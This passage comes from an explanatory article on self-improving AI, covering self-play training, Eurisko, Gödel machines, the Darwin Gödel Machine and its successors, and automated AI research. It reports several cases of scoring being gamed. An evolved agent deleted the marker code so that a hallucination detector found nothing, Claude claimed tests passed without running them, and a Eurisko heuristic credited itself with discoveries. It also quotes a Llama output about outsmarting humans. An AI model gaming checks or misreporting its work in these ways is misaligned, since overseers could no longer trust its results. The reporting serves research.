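| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The 7B Coder model scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, which used 57,000 of them. Mathematics scores improved more than coding scores in all five cases, although the exercises were all about programs. Models that other researchers trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

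Learning to set better exercises contributed little. When the researchers trained the ordinary 7B model only to solve exercises and not to set them, it still scored 45.4 overall, compared with 46.8 for the full system. Restricting it to deduction exercises lowered its score more, to 43.3. Most of the benefit seems to have come from practising several kinds of reasoning with a reliable checker.

### Letting the answers vote

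A Python interpreter can mark only exercises about programs. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model marks its own answers by vote. The method starts with two copies of the model, a setter and a solver. In each round, the setter first practises writing questions that the solver answers inconsistently. It then writes 8,000 mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. The solver then trains on the questions for which that answer appeared three to seven times.

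After three rounds, Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score had risen from 42.6 to 49.1. In the team's own tests, R-Zero, which has no checker, also did better in mathematics than Absolute Zero with all four starting models.

The gains did not last. Huang and colleagues continued to a fourth round and tried a version in which a single model filled both roles. They compared the vote with answers from Google's Gemini to find out how often the vote was right.

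| Round | Score, two models | Vote correct | Score, one model | Vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

Larger models improved for more rounds before their scores fell. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, reached its best score in the first round and then declined. *R-Diverse* (2026) continued R-Zero to a fifth round with the 4-billion-weight model and reports a score of 42.9, nearly back to its starting score.

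### What "zero data" leaves out

Both papers have "zero data" in their titles. The phrase is accurate about the exercises, since neither system used a collection of human-written problems or answers, but it would be misleading about the model as a whole. Llama 3.1, one of Absolute Zero's starting models, had already been trained on trillions of words, including many programs, textbooks and worked solutions, whereas AlphaZero started with random weights.

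The instructions rely on the model's earlier training on human text. R-Zero's prompt describes the setter as an expert at writing competition problems, lists fields such as algebra and geometry, and calls for questions that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. A model without knowledge of human mathematics and schools could not follow this prompt.

The results also depend on the starting model. Absolute Zero raised Llama's overall score by 3.2 points and that of the similarly sized Qwen Coder model by about 10. The Coder model also started behind the ordinary Qwen 7B model in mathematics and finished slightly ahead, which suggests that its greater knowledge of code helped it learn more from the practice.

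During training, the Llama version once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such systems still need oversight. A single passage doesn't show that the model had this goal. The idea probably came from the original training text, since the model is unlikely to have picked it up from Python exercises.

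People also chose the kinds of exercise, the reward formulas and the rules for rejecting bad questions. The system developed its own course of practice, starting from a model that already knew most of the subject.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers have argued since April 2025 about whether practice only makes a model use its existing knowledge more reliably. If so, more practice will not turn a modest mind into a mature one. Most of this research has used models that practised on human-written problems.

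Their main measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once. If training raises the chance per attempt to 80%, the model becomes far more useful without learning to do anything it couldn't do before.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. (Several of them also worked on Absolute Zero.) Trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. During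 one training run, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the success rate within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On one test, an original model solved 25 of these problems, and at least one chain of reasoning was valid for 24 of them. The researchers also found that the training method mattered, because learning from a stronger model's solutions raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

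A reply from June 2026, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argues that pass@256 is misleading. Further practice on problems that a model can already solve barely raises this score and can lower it, because the model's answers become less varied, and this loss can hide new abilities. Among the problems that the original model had never solved, some became solvable during training. Practicing only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's score.

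In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why progress on such problems is slow. If every attempt at a problem fails, training has no successful attempt to compare with the failures, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn. Cai and colleagues added worked solutions from a teacher for 20 difficult problems in each of three rounds. Pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the original models' average, while ordinary practice lowered it by 0.5. This shows that a little teaching can extend what a model can do, but not that a model can make the same progress alone.

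Researchers who study the networks' internal workings also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that have no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changes a model's final outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both could be right, because the two studies measured different things.

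The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a cautious consensus that practice mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond them. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), experiments suggest that models can learn to combine skills they already have, but it remains unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. Much of school mathematics consists of combining old skills, so a learner can still make a lot of progress this way. However, the range of skills in the starting model then matters a lot.

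### Producing answers and checking them

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand, but multiplying 89 by 97 to check the answer takes a few seconds. A model can use this gap to improve by producing many answers, picking out the good ones and learning from them. Picking adds nothing if the model is no better at judging answers than at producing them.

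R-Zero's majority vote is a weak test of correctness because it reinforces whatever answer the model already gives most often. If a solver answers a yes-or-no question eleven times, and each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time, so training on the majority answer usually helps. At 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and training usually makes the mistake more common.

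The setter makes this worse by favouring questions on which the solver's answers disagree, because the vote is least reliable on those. A badly worded question can cause as much disagreement as a hard one. Partly for this reason, Huang and colleagues discard questions with very little agreement among the answers. They acknowledge that their method suits subjects with definite answers and would be difficult to apply to creative writing or conversation.

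In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the solver's reward or the choice of exercises matters more for keeping training stable. A strict filter on which exercises entered training kept it stable with every reward they tried, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without the filter, none of the rewards kept it stable. Giving the setter access to the correct answers made things worse when the solver was still rewarded for agreeing with itself, because the cleaner exercises helped it settle faster on answers that were consistent but wrong. A reliable checker is therefore most useful before practice begins, when it can keep bad exercises out.

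Other projects have looked for ways to check answers outside mathematics and simple programs. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to answer questions with a search engine and uses the search results to support both the questions and the answers. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a model invent planning and allocation problems, then uses specialised software to find the correct answers. Each extends the method to one more subject where a machine can establish the answer, but not to questions a machine can't settle, such as whether an apology was sincere.

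In their survey of self-improving AI, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) see reliable internal evaluation as a problem that has persisted since the 1980s. People can't always check their own answers either, but they get corrections from other people and from events, such as a bridge collapse.

### Learning from one's own output

Even if its answers are correct, a model that learns mainly from its own output can lose variety. Suppose an unusual word appears in one of every 100 sentences a model writes, and a second model learns only from 100 of these sentences. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. In that case, the word is missing from the second model's training data, and from that of any later model that learns only from the second model's output.

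Language models can get worse when they are trained on text written by earlier versions of themselves, a problem researchers call model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024 by training each new version of a small language model on text written by the previous one. By the ninth version, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in the training material greatly reduced the damage.

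Absolute Zero and R-Zero are less exposed to this than a model that learns to copy everything it writes, because they reward some outputs and discard others. Narrowing can still occur while scores improve. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that self-training improved models' first attempts but made their answers less varied and their results worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

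Something like this may explain R-Zero's decline better than wrong votes do. The 0.6B model began to get worse when about 71% of its votes were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. If wrong votes were the main cause, the model with more accurate votes should have kept improving for longer. Huang and colleagues suggest that a loss of variety, or a build-up of the model's own biases, may be a deeper cause.

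They had already tried to protect variety by reducing the setter's reward for questions worded like others in the same batch. Without this penalty, the 4B model's mathematics score was 3.3 points lower. *R-Diverse*, which focuses on question variety, improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6 with the same starting model. Other methods have levelled off without collapsing. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports that an imitation-based method made most of its progress in the first three rounds and little in the next three.

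### Two hundred rounds

The longest-lasting improvement came from Stanford University, where Bailey, Wen and colleagues (*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, 2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 for about 200 rounds. It was still solving new problems at the end. The model writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step.

Bailey and colleagues gave the solver 3,323 problems. In each round, it attempts every problem eight times. For each problem it has never solved, the setter writes a related but easier exercise, which the solver also attempts. A third copy of the model, called the Guide, scores the exercises for relevance and clarity. The setter's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a score for difficulty, so an exercise needs a good score on both.

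Over a long run without the Guide, the setter learned to write lengthy, awkward statements. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems. These exercises were hard enough to earn a reward but taught the solver little that it needed. When the setter also no longer had access to the unsolved problems, its exercises didn't help the solver. A setter that was never trained ran out of useful exercises because the solver soon mastered everything that setter was likely to write.

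The solver's answers also had to vary. With one common training method, they became almost identical from one attempt to the next, so the solver solved each exercise either every time or never. The setter earned no reward in either case and stopped learning.

The researchers estimate that with the Guide, the solver would eventually solve about 67% of the problems, 7 percentage points more than with ordinary practice. It solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary practice never solved, which is good evidence that self-set exercises can take a model beyond what it would reach by repeating the original problems.

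After 6.3 million attempts, the 7B model had solved more of the problems than a version with 671 billion weights solved in four tries at each. The comparison favors the small model, because its total includes every problem it solved at any point in training, and by the end it had tried each one about 1,600 times. But giving the untrained model more attempts worked less well, so the training did contribute.

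Two hundred rounds also can't be compared directly with R-Zero's three, because the rounds differ in size. The number of tokens produced during training is a better measure. It was more than 6 billion, and the researchers describe the training run as much longer than those in earlier work. The first stage of Llama 3.1's training still used about 2,500 times as much text.

People and other models helped a lot. The solver already had extensive training in Lean, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini removed problems that were impossible to prove. The researchers read the setter's exercises during a long trial run and revised the Guide's instructions whenever they noticed a new flaw. They also trained the Guide to present its scores properly, using 2,048 examples from another OpenAI model. The Guide did not learn during the 200 rounds, and Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest problems to require a Guide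 that does.

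## Programs that rewrite their own code, from Eurisko to the Darwin Gödel Machine

When a language model trains on exercises it sets itself, its weights change, but the program that marks the answers and adjusts the weights stays as people wrote it. A program that edits its own code could in principle change the marking and training code too. Researchers have tried to build such programs since the 1970s.

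### Lenat's rules of thumb

In the mid-1970s at Stanford University, Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM to find out whether a computer could discover mathematics. AM began with about 115 simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 240 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to give a function the same input twice, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. AM used other heuristics to score how interesting each possible task was, and always worked on the one with the highest score.

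AM started with sets and worked its way to counting, arithmetic and prime numbers. It also conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have known as a conjecture since 1742. It could not prove anything, and after a while most of its new ideas were pointless. Lenat thought this was because AM was still using rules of thumb about sets when it reached number theory, and had no way to write better ones.

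His next program, Eurisko, stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so heuristics could examine and change one another. Each heuristic had a worth score, which rose when it helped produce something valuable.

In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to enter a national tournament of Traveller, a science fiction game in which each player designs a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits. Eurisko simulated battles between possible fleets and revised both the fleets and its own rules for designing them. It produced a fleet of 96 ships, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured, and Lenat won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again. They then told him they would end the tournament if he won a third time, and he stopped entering.

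Lenat and Eurisko designed the fleets together. After every 12 hours or so of computing, Lenat reviewed the program's results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won without the other. The game had exact rules and a simulator, the kind of setting where AlphaGo Zero later did well.

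One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote quickly reached almost the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery. Lenat did not understand its success at first. Eurisko's heuristics could edit the whole program, including any safeguard against such tricks, so Lenat eventually stopped them from editing a small part of the code. Another new heuristic marked all machine-written heuristics for deletion, including itself, and was among the first to be removed.

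### Why the discoveries ran out

Lenat and John Seely Brown argued in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983) that AM had benefited from a lucky match between mathematics and Lisp, the language Lenat wrote it in. AM made new concepts by changing short pieces of Lisp code. One function, for example, checked whether two lists were equal by comparing their first items and then doing the same with the rest. Deleting the comparison of items leaves a function that checks only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of a number.

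Small changes to a short mathematical definition in Lisp often produce another meaningful definition. A heuristic took much more code, and small changes to it almost always produced something useless. Lenat, not Eurisko, therefore designed a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts. This helped Eurisko because changing one part usually produced a meaningful heuristic.

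A random search for improvements to code can find simple ones quickly and then almost none. Suppose there are 100 possible changes and one of them is useful. The search will find it after about 100 tries. If the next improvement needs five correct changes together, and none of them helps alone, the search will take about 100<sup>5</sup>, or ten billion, tries.

In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's published account of AM did not match the program, which makes it harder to say how much AM found on its own. Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project in which people wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand.

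### The bootstrap fallacy

Critics who called unlimited self-improvement a "bootstrap fallacy" came to use AM and Eurisko as their standard examples. Hall calls this ironic, because the two programs came closer than any others to the kind of learning that researchers wanted. He adds that genetic programming, which evolves programs by random change and selection, had reached the same limit.

The critics also argued that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee, and that people learn fastest in childhood and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. Since no known mind improves itself at an accelerating rate, they thought that anyone who expected a machine to do so should explain how.

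Hall replies that evolution had the same problem as AM. Each new structure increases the number of possible next steps, so evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, so it must have some way of keeping the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and programmers might be able to copy it. This is a reasonable argument that the ceiling is not inevitable, but it doesn't identify the method. Evolution also had far more time and far larger populations than any program.

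Hall expected unlimited self-improvement to need a community of machines at the level of research scientists, so he thought any takeoff would be slower than others imagined. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. Language models have overturned that prediction, since they are especially good at programming, the skill a self-editing program needs most.

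### A machine that waits for proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-editing program that would never make a change on a guess. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works as follows:

1. Its designers give it a formal description of its hardware, its own code, what they know about its environment, and a measure of success called utility.
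2. One part of the program works on ordinary tasks, while another part, the proof searcher, goes through possible proofs.
3. The program rewrites itself when the searcher proves that a particular change would bring more expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.

The rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. If the formal description is correct, the machine never makes a change that it should have expected to be harmful. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-authored, points out that the original theory also accounts for the time spent on proofs, which the machine could have used to earn rewards.

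Proofs of this kind are almost impossible to obtain for useful changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a programming assistant that gains a tool for running tests. The tool may help, or it may confuse the language model behind the assistant. The result depends on how that model was trained and what work it gets, so nobody can derive it from the code.

Even where a proof exists, finding it can take far too long. If a searcher has ten options at each step, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible proofs of 100 steps. Gödel also showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of these could be about whether a change would help. According to Yu and colleagues, nobody had a workable version until there were powerful language-model agents. The systems built with those agents mostly replaced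 the proof with a test.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from May 2025, improves a coding agent, which is a language model plus code that lets it read, write and run programs. Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms, is a co-author. The agent's task is to fix problems in software, and its own code is software, so it can work on itself. A language model's changes to a long program are much better than AM's random edits were, because the model has learned from human code what usually works.

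The first agent was deliberately simple. It had one tool for running commands and another for editing files, which could only replace a whole file at once. The system then repeated a loop:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive, which at first contains only the original agent.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
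3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the improvement. The result is the child.
4. The child tries ten programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, 50 more. The system tests the most promising agents on another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

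1 / (1 + e<sup>−10 × (score − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The first part is larger for agents with high scores, and the second is larger for agents with few children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and already has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be chosen. This lets the system return to an idea that did not help at first. The best agent's line of descent included two agents that did worse than their parents.

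### From 20% to 50%

Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on part of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from public software projects. Hidden tests check each fix. All agents used the same language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original.

The agents had improved their tools and working methods. They learned to view a few lines of a file at a time and replace an exact piece of text, instead of rewriting the whole file. Later versions made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best. Human programmers had already built similar features into other coding agents. The result was about as good as the best openly available agent designed by people, but worse than the best commercial ones.

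One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly for the use of language models. Each of the 80 new agents therefore cost about $275. Training a large model costs far more, but this run improved only a small amount of code around an existing model.

The researchers repeated the experiment with parts of the method removed. They also used a second collection, Polyglot, which has shorter tasks in several programming languages. There the agents ran on another OpenAI model, o3-mini.

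| Version | SWE-bench tasks solved | Polyglot tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit weakened everything after it. When the original agent made all the edits, the system still gained 19 of the full version's 30 points on SWE-bench. Letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11. The archive therefore mattered more than the improved editors, and people had written the code that ran it.

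These scores are somewhat inflated, because the system used the same tasks to choose its best agents, and choosing the highest of many scores favours agents that got lucky. On the whole Polyglot collection, the best agent solved 30.7% of the tasks, compared with 38.0% on the smaller set. The original agent's score hardly changed, so the gain was nearly a third smaller.

Some of the improvements also worked with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the tasks in the best SWE-bench agent, compared with 19.0% in the original agent. The gains were much smaller on Polyglot, where the agent code that had evolved with o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 35.6% to 36.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 32.0% to 33.3%. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but each Polyglot gain amounts to only about three of the 225 tasks.

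### The agent that removed the detector

The researchers found cheating in a separate experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a test and the test had passed, when it had not used any tool. The researchers asked the system to evolve an agent that did this less often.

To detect invented tool results, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. The scoring program checked for this on three tasks and gave up to 2 points.

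One agent scored 1.67 without cheating, for example by removing invented tool results from the text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits by deleting the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The detector then found nothing, but the problem remained. The agents could not see the scoring code in this experiment, and Zhang and colleagues report that such cheating was more common when agents could read it.

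This is much like Eurisko's credit-claiming heuristic from more than forty years earlier. In both cases, a search for higher scores found a fault in the scoring, which required no intention to deceive. Lenat solved the problem in Eurisko by protecting part of its code. In the newer case, hiding the scoring program wasn't enough because the agent could edit the code that contained the markers.

In the main experiment, the researchers read edits and logs and found no sign that agents had memorised the answers. Memorisation was a risk because the model that proposed improvements had access to the hidden tests. SWE-bench is also widely used, so some of its tasks were probably in the language models' training data.

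### Judging agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents largely by how well they program. Wang and colleagues tested whether parents that program well produce more successful descendants, and found only a weak connection. Across two earlier systems and two collections of tasks, the score used to choose parents had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.44 with their descendants' later success, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

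The second earlier system was the Self-Improving Coding Agent, also from 2025. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as the first coding agent to edit its whole codebase without a separate agent in charge of the edits.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues first presented in October 2025, judges an agent by its whole "clade", the biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

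clade score = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A solves six of ten tasks, and its three children solve three of ten each. A's clade score is 15/40, or 37.5%. Agent B solves only four of ten, but its three children solve six each, so its clade score is 22/40, or 55%. A system that used only individual scores would select A over B, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to select B, because it chooses by clade score and partly at random so that other lines can still be selected. The clade score's correlation with later success was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

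The new system can also stop testing a poor agent early. Under the older method, an agent that failed nine tasks in a row would still take up tests that a better agent could have used. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.67%), while its two rivals solved 30 (50%) and 32 (53.33%). It also needed less than half as much computing time as one of those rivals.

The researchers also prove that, with perfect knowledge of every clade's prospects, the method could act as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that proofs require no resources, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, and that only the last agent's score matters. The result usefully links the two ideas, but its assumptions remove most of the difficulties that made the original machine impractical. The paper's claim of "human-level" development means only that the evolved agent code did as well as the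 best officially checked human-designed code when both ran on strong language models.

### What the systems can change

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions that o1 followed to find the next improvement, and no agent could edit them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single program, called a hyperagent, that combines an agent that does the task with an agent that makes the edits. The editing agent can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

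| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and working methods | Agents edit them | Agents edit them |
| Procedure for deciding what to improve | People wrote it | Agents edit it |
| Choice of parents | People wrote it | People wrote it, apart from a preliminary test |
| Tasks and scoring | People chose them | People chose them |
| Language model | Unchanged | Unchanged |

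The language model does most of the reasoning in both systems, and its capability doesn't change during a run. The systems improve the tools and procedures around it. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly separates a system's changeable state, such as the agent code and the archive, from its resources, such as the model and the feedback from tests. The paper proves that if the resources stay fixed, one unchanging program with the same resources could simulate the whole process of self-editing. Self-editing therefore can't enable a system to solve problems that were impossible in principle with those resources, though it can still make the system much faster or more reliable.

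Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine at programming and much better on other tasks. When predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, the best hyperagents got a median of 71% right over five runs, compared with 63% for a reviewing agent designed by people. Another task was to write a reward function, the formula used to score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The hyperagents practised on rewards for walking forward, then had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. Most of them found that jumping worked better than standing tall.

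The original Darwin Gödel Machine typically scored zero on both tests because its instructions only covered programming. After the researchers rewrote the instructions by hand for the new subjects, it scored 59% on the papers and came close to the hyperagents on the robot task. The remaining differences were not statistically significant. Hyperagents therefore matched the hand-adapted system and saved people the work of adapting it.

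However, the starting score on the papers exaggerates the improvement. The first agent scored 0% because it did not give its answers in the required format, even though random guessing would get many of them right. Part of what the hyperagents learned was how to format their answers.

### Better reasons for an edit

The systems described so far usually chose each edit after looking at a single failure. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, from August 2026, an agent can also compare its own attempts at two different tasks, or its failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the first agent tries to work out what the other did differently and adapts the idea to its own code.

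Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, compared their new system with the older Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same language model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), starting agent and number of tests. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the new system's score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the older system reached 73.3%. On a similar number of Polyglot tasks, the new system rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, and the older one reached 77.9%. The two runs took about 96 and 40 hours on eight graphics processors.

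The Polyglot result is impressive, and some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Without further changes, the agent that evolved on Polyglot solved 26.7% of the tasks in a harder collection, up from 16.7% for the original agent. The agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine got slightly worse, at 13.3%.

The SWE-bench lead is only three tasks, though, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs. When they removed the comparison between agents but kept the one between tasks, the system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, lower than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither. Either comparing tasks without comparing agents hurts performance, or luck accounts for a few points in a single run.

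In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (October 2026), Darzi, Balija and He tried to predict which edits were worth testing, because testing new agents uses most of the resources in these systems. They made and tested 96 edits, then used the results to fit a simple formula that scores a proposed edit from the success rate of the agent being edited and eight numbers that summarise the changed text. At each step, a language model proposes eight edits, and the system tests only the one with the highest score. The researchers ran each experiment twelve times.

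The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured results, at 0.18 to 0.34. With the same number of tests, the method did slightly better on tasks not used in the search than choosing parents as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. The largest gap on short Python problems was 87.0% against 85.1%, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.87 to 4.70 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two methods were practically equal, at 86.6% and 86.5%.

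### Scores that look comparable

All these systems have results on Polyglot, but it would be a mistake to rank them by their final scores.

| System | Language model in the agent | Polyglot tasks scored | Start | End | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o3-mini | Full collection | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Hyperagents | Same settings as above | Full collection | 8.4% | 26.7% | 18.3 |
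| Huxley-Gödel Machine, run by Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Subset of about 60 | 50.8% | 77.9% | 27.1 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Subset of about 60 | 50.8% | 93.2% | 42.4 |
| Darzi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 145 kept out of the search | 57.4% | 65.2% | 7.8 |
| Darzi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 145 kept out of the search | 22.0% | 28.4% | 6.4 |

The starting scores differ by almost 50 points because the systems began with different language models and first agents. On SWE-bench, the Mendel Gödel Machine started at 68.3%, above the 50% at which the Darwin Gödel Machine had finished. A reader who saw only the final scores could mistake progress by the companies that train language models for progress in self-improvement.

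The smallest gains come from the experiments that kept the test tasks completely separate and repeated every run twelve times. Those experiments also used a simpler agent, so the stricter testing can't account for the whole difference. But the stricter testing is a good reason to expect some of the larger gains to shrink under the same conditions.

### Did better programmers become better at improving themselves?

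Zhang and colleagues assumed that agents that were better at programming would also be better at improving agents, since editing an agent is a programming task. Their comparison runs give this some support. The full system scored about ten points higher on both SWE-bench and Polyglot than a version in which the original agent made all the edits. That gap is much larger than the variation between three repeated runs on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the other version.

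But the weak correlations Wang and colleagues found show that an agent's programming score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Fixing other people's software takes some of the same skills as self-improvement, but an agent can be good at it and still make changes to itself that don't produce better descendants.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues directly tested an agent's ability to make improvements. They took an agent that had evolved on one set of subjects, stopped it from changing itself, and gave it 50 rounds to improve a different agent at grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems, a new subject. They scored it by how much better the best agent it produced was than the one it started with.

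The original editor typically achieved no improvement. Editors that had evolved in the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved almost none, even with instructions adapted by hand. The hyperagents' editors produced a substantial improvement, and nearly all of it came from the evolved editor rather than the task agent that came with it. These editors had learned to keep a memory between rounds and to track which changes had worked, which are useful in any subject.

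This result is the best evidence so far that a self-editing program can get better at making improvements, not just at its original task. The size of the gain is hard to interpret, because the agent being improved once again started at zero for failing to answer in the required form. The researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, in which each gain makes the next one faster.

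Acceleration would be difficult if the language model stayed fixed. Once an agent has good tools, a memory and a sound way to check its work, its remaining mistakes come increasingly from the model, which editing the agent's code doesn't retrain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future system could rewrite the training program for its own model, but they didn't include this in their experiments because training a model takes so much computation. AI companies already have the computers to try it.

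## AI companies that hand AI research to their own models

By 2026, AI companies were using language models for much of the work of building better ones. A model could write training code, prepare data and run experiments, and the resulting model would help build the next. This loop can also improve the model itself, while the self-editing agents changed only the program around a fixed language model.

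*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, relays Anthropic's account of the stages of handing AI research to AI models. Until 2023, people wrote all the code. Chatbots then began to help, followed by agents that could write and run programs on their own. By mid-2026, some agents were delegating work to other agents. In the last stage, agents would design and train their own successors.

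### A loop that runs through a company

People stay involved in developing this kind of system after they start it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive self-improvement can come from a whole research operation of agents, people, automated tests and computers, so it doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself.

People at AI companies set the goals, buy the chips and decide which models to release. According to Der Spiegel (2026), they still choose which part of the code the AI should improve. Anthropic's developers have to check the AI's code line by line, because it too often invents something that doesn't work.

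The process looks more like evolution than childhood, since companies keep replacing their models with new ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares human genes to the code and designs that one generation of AI passes to the next. But a generation of AI can also pass on training data, so its successors can inherit some of what it learned. The paper counts better data as a second route to recursive improvement, and the division of labour among many specialised agents as a third.

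### Five levels of self-improvement

In September 2026, Yi Duan and colleagues at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which ranks self-improving systems by how much of the process they control. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the levels roughly as follows:

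| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out improvement procedures that people designed |
| 2 | Chooses how to improve itself |
| 3 and 4 | Works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after release |
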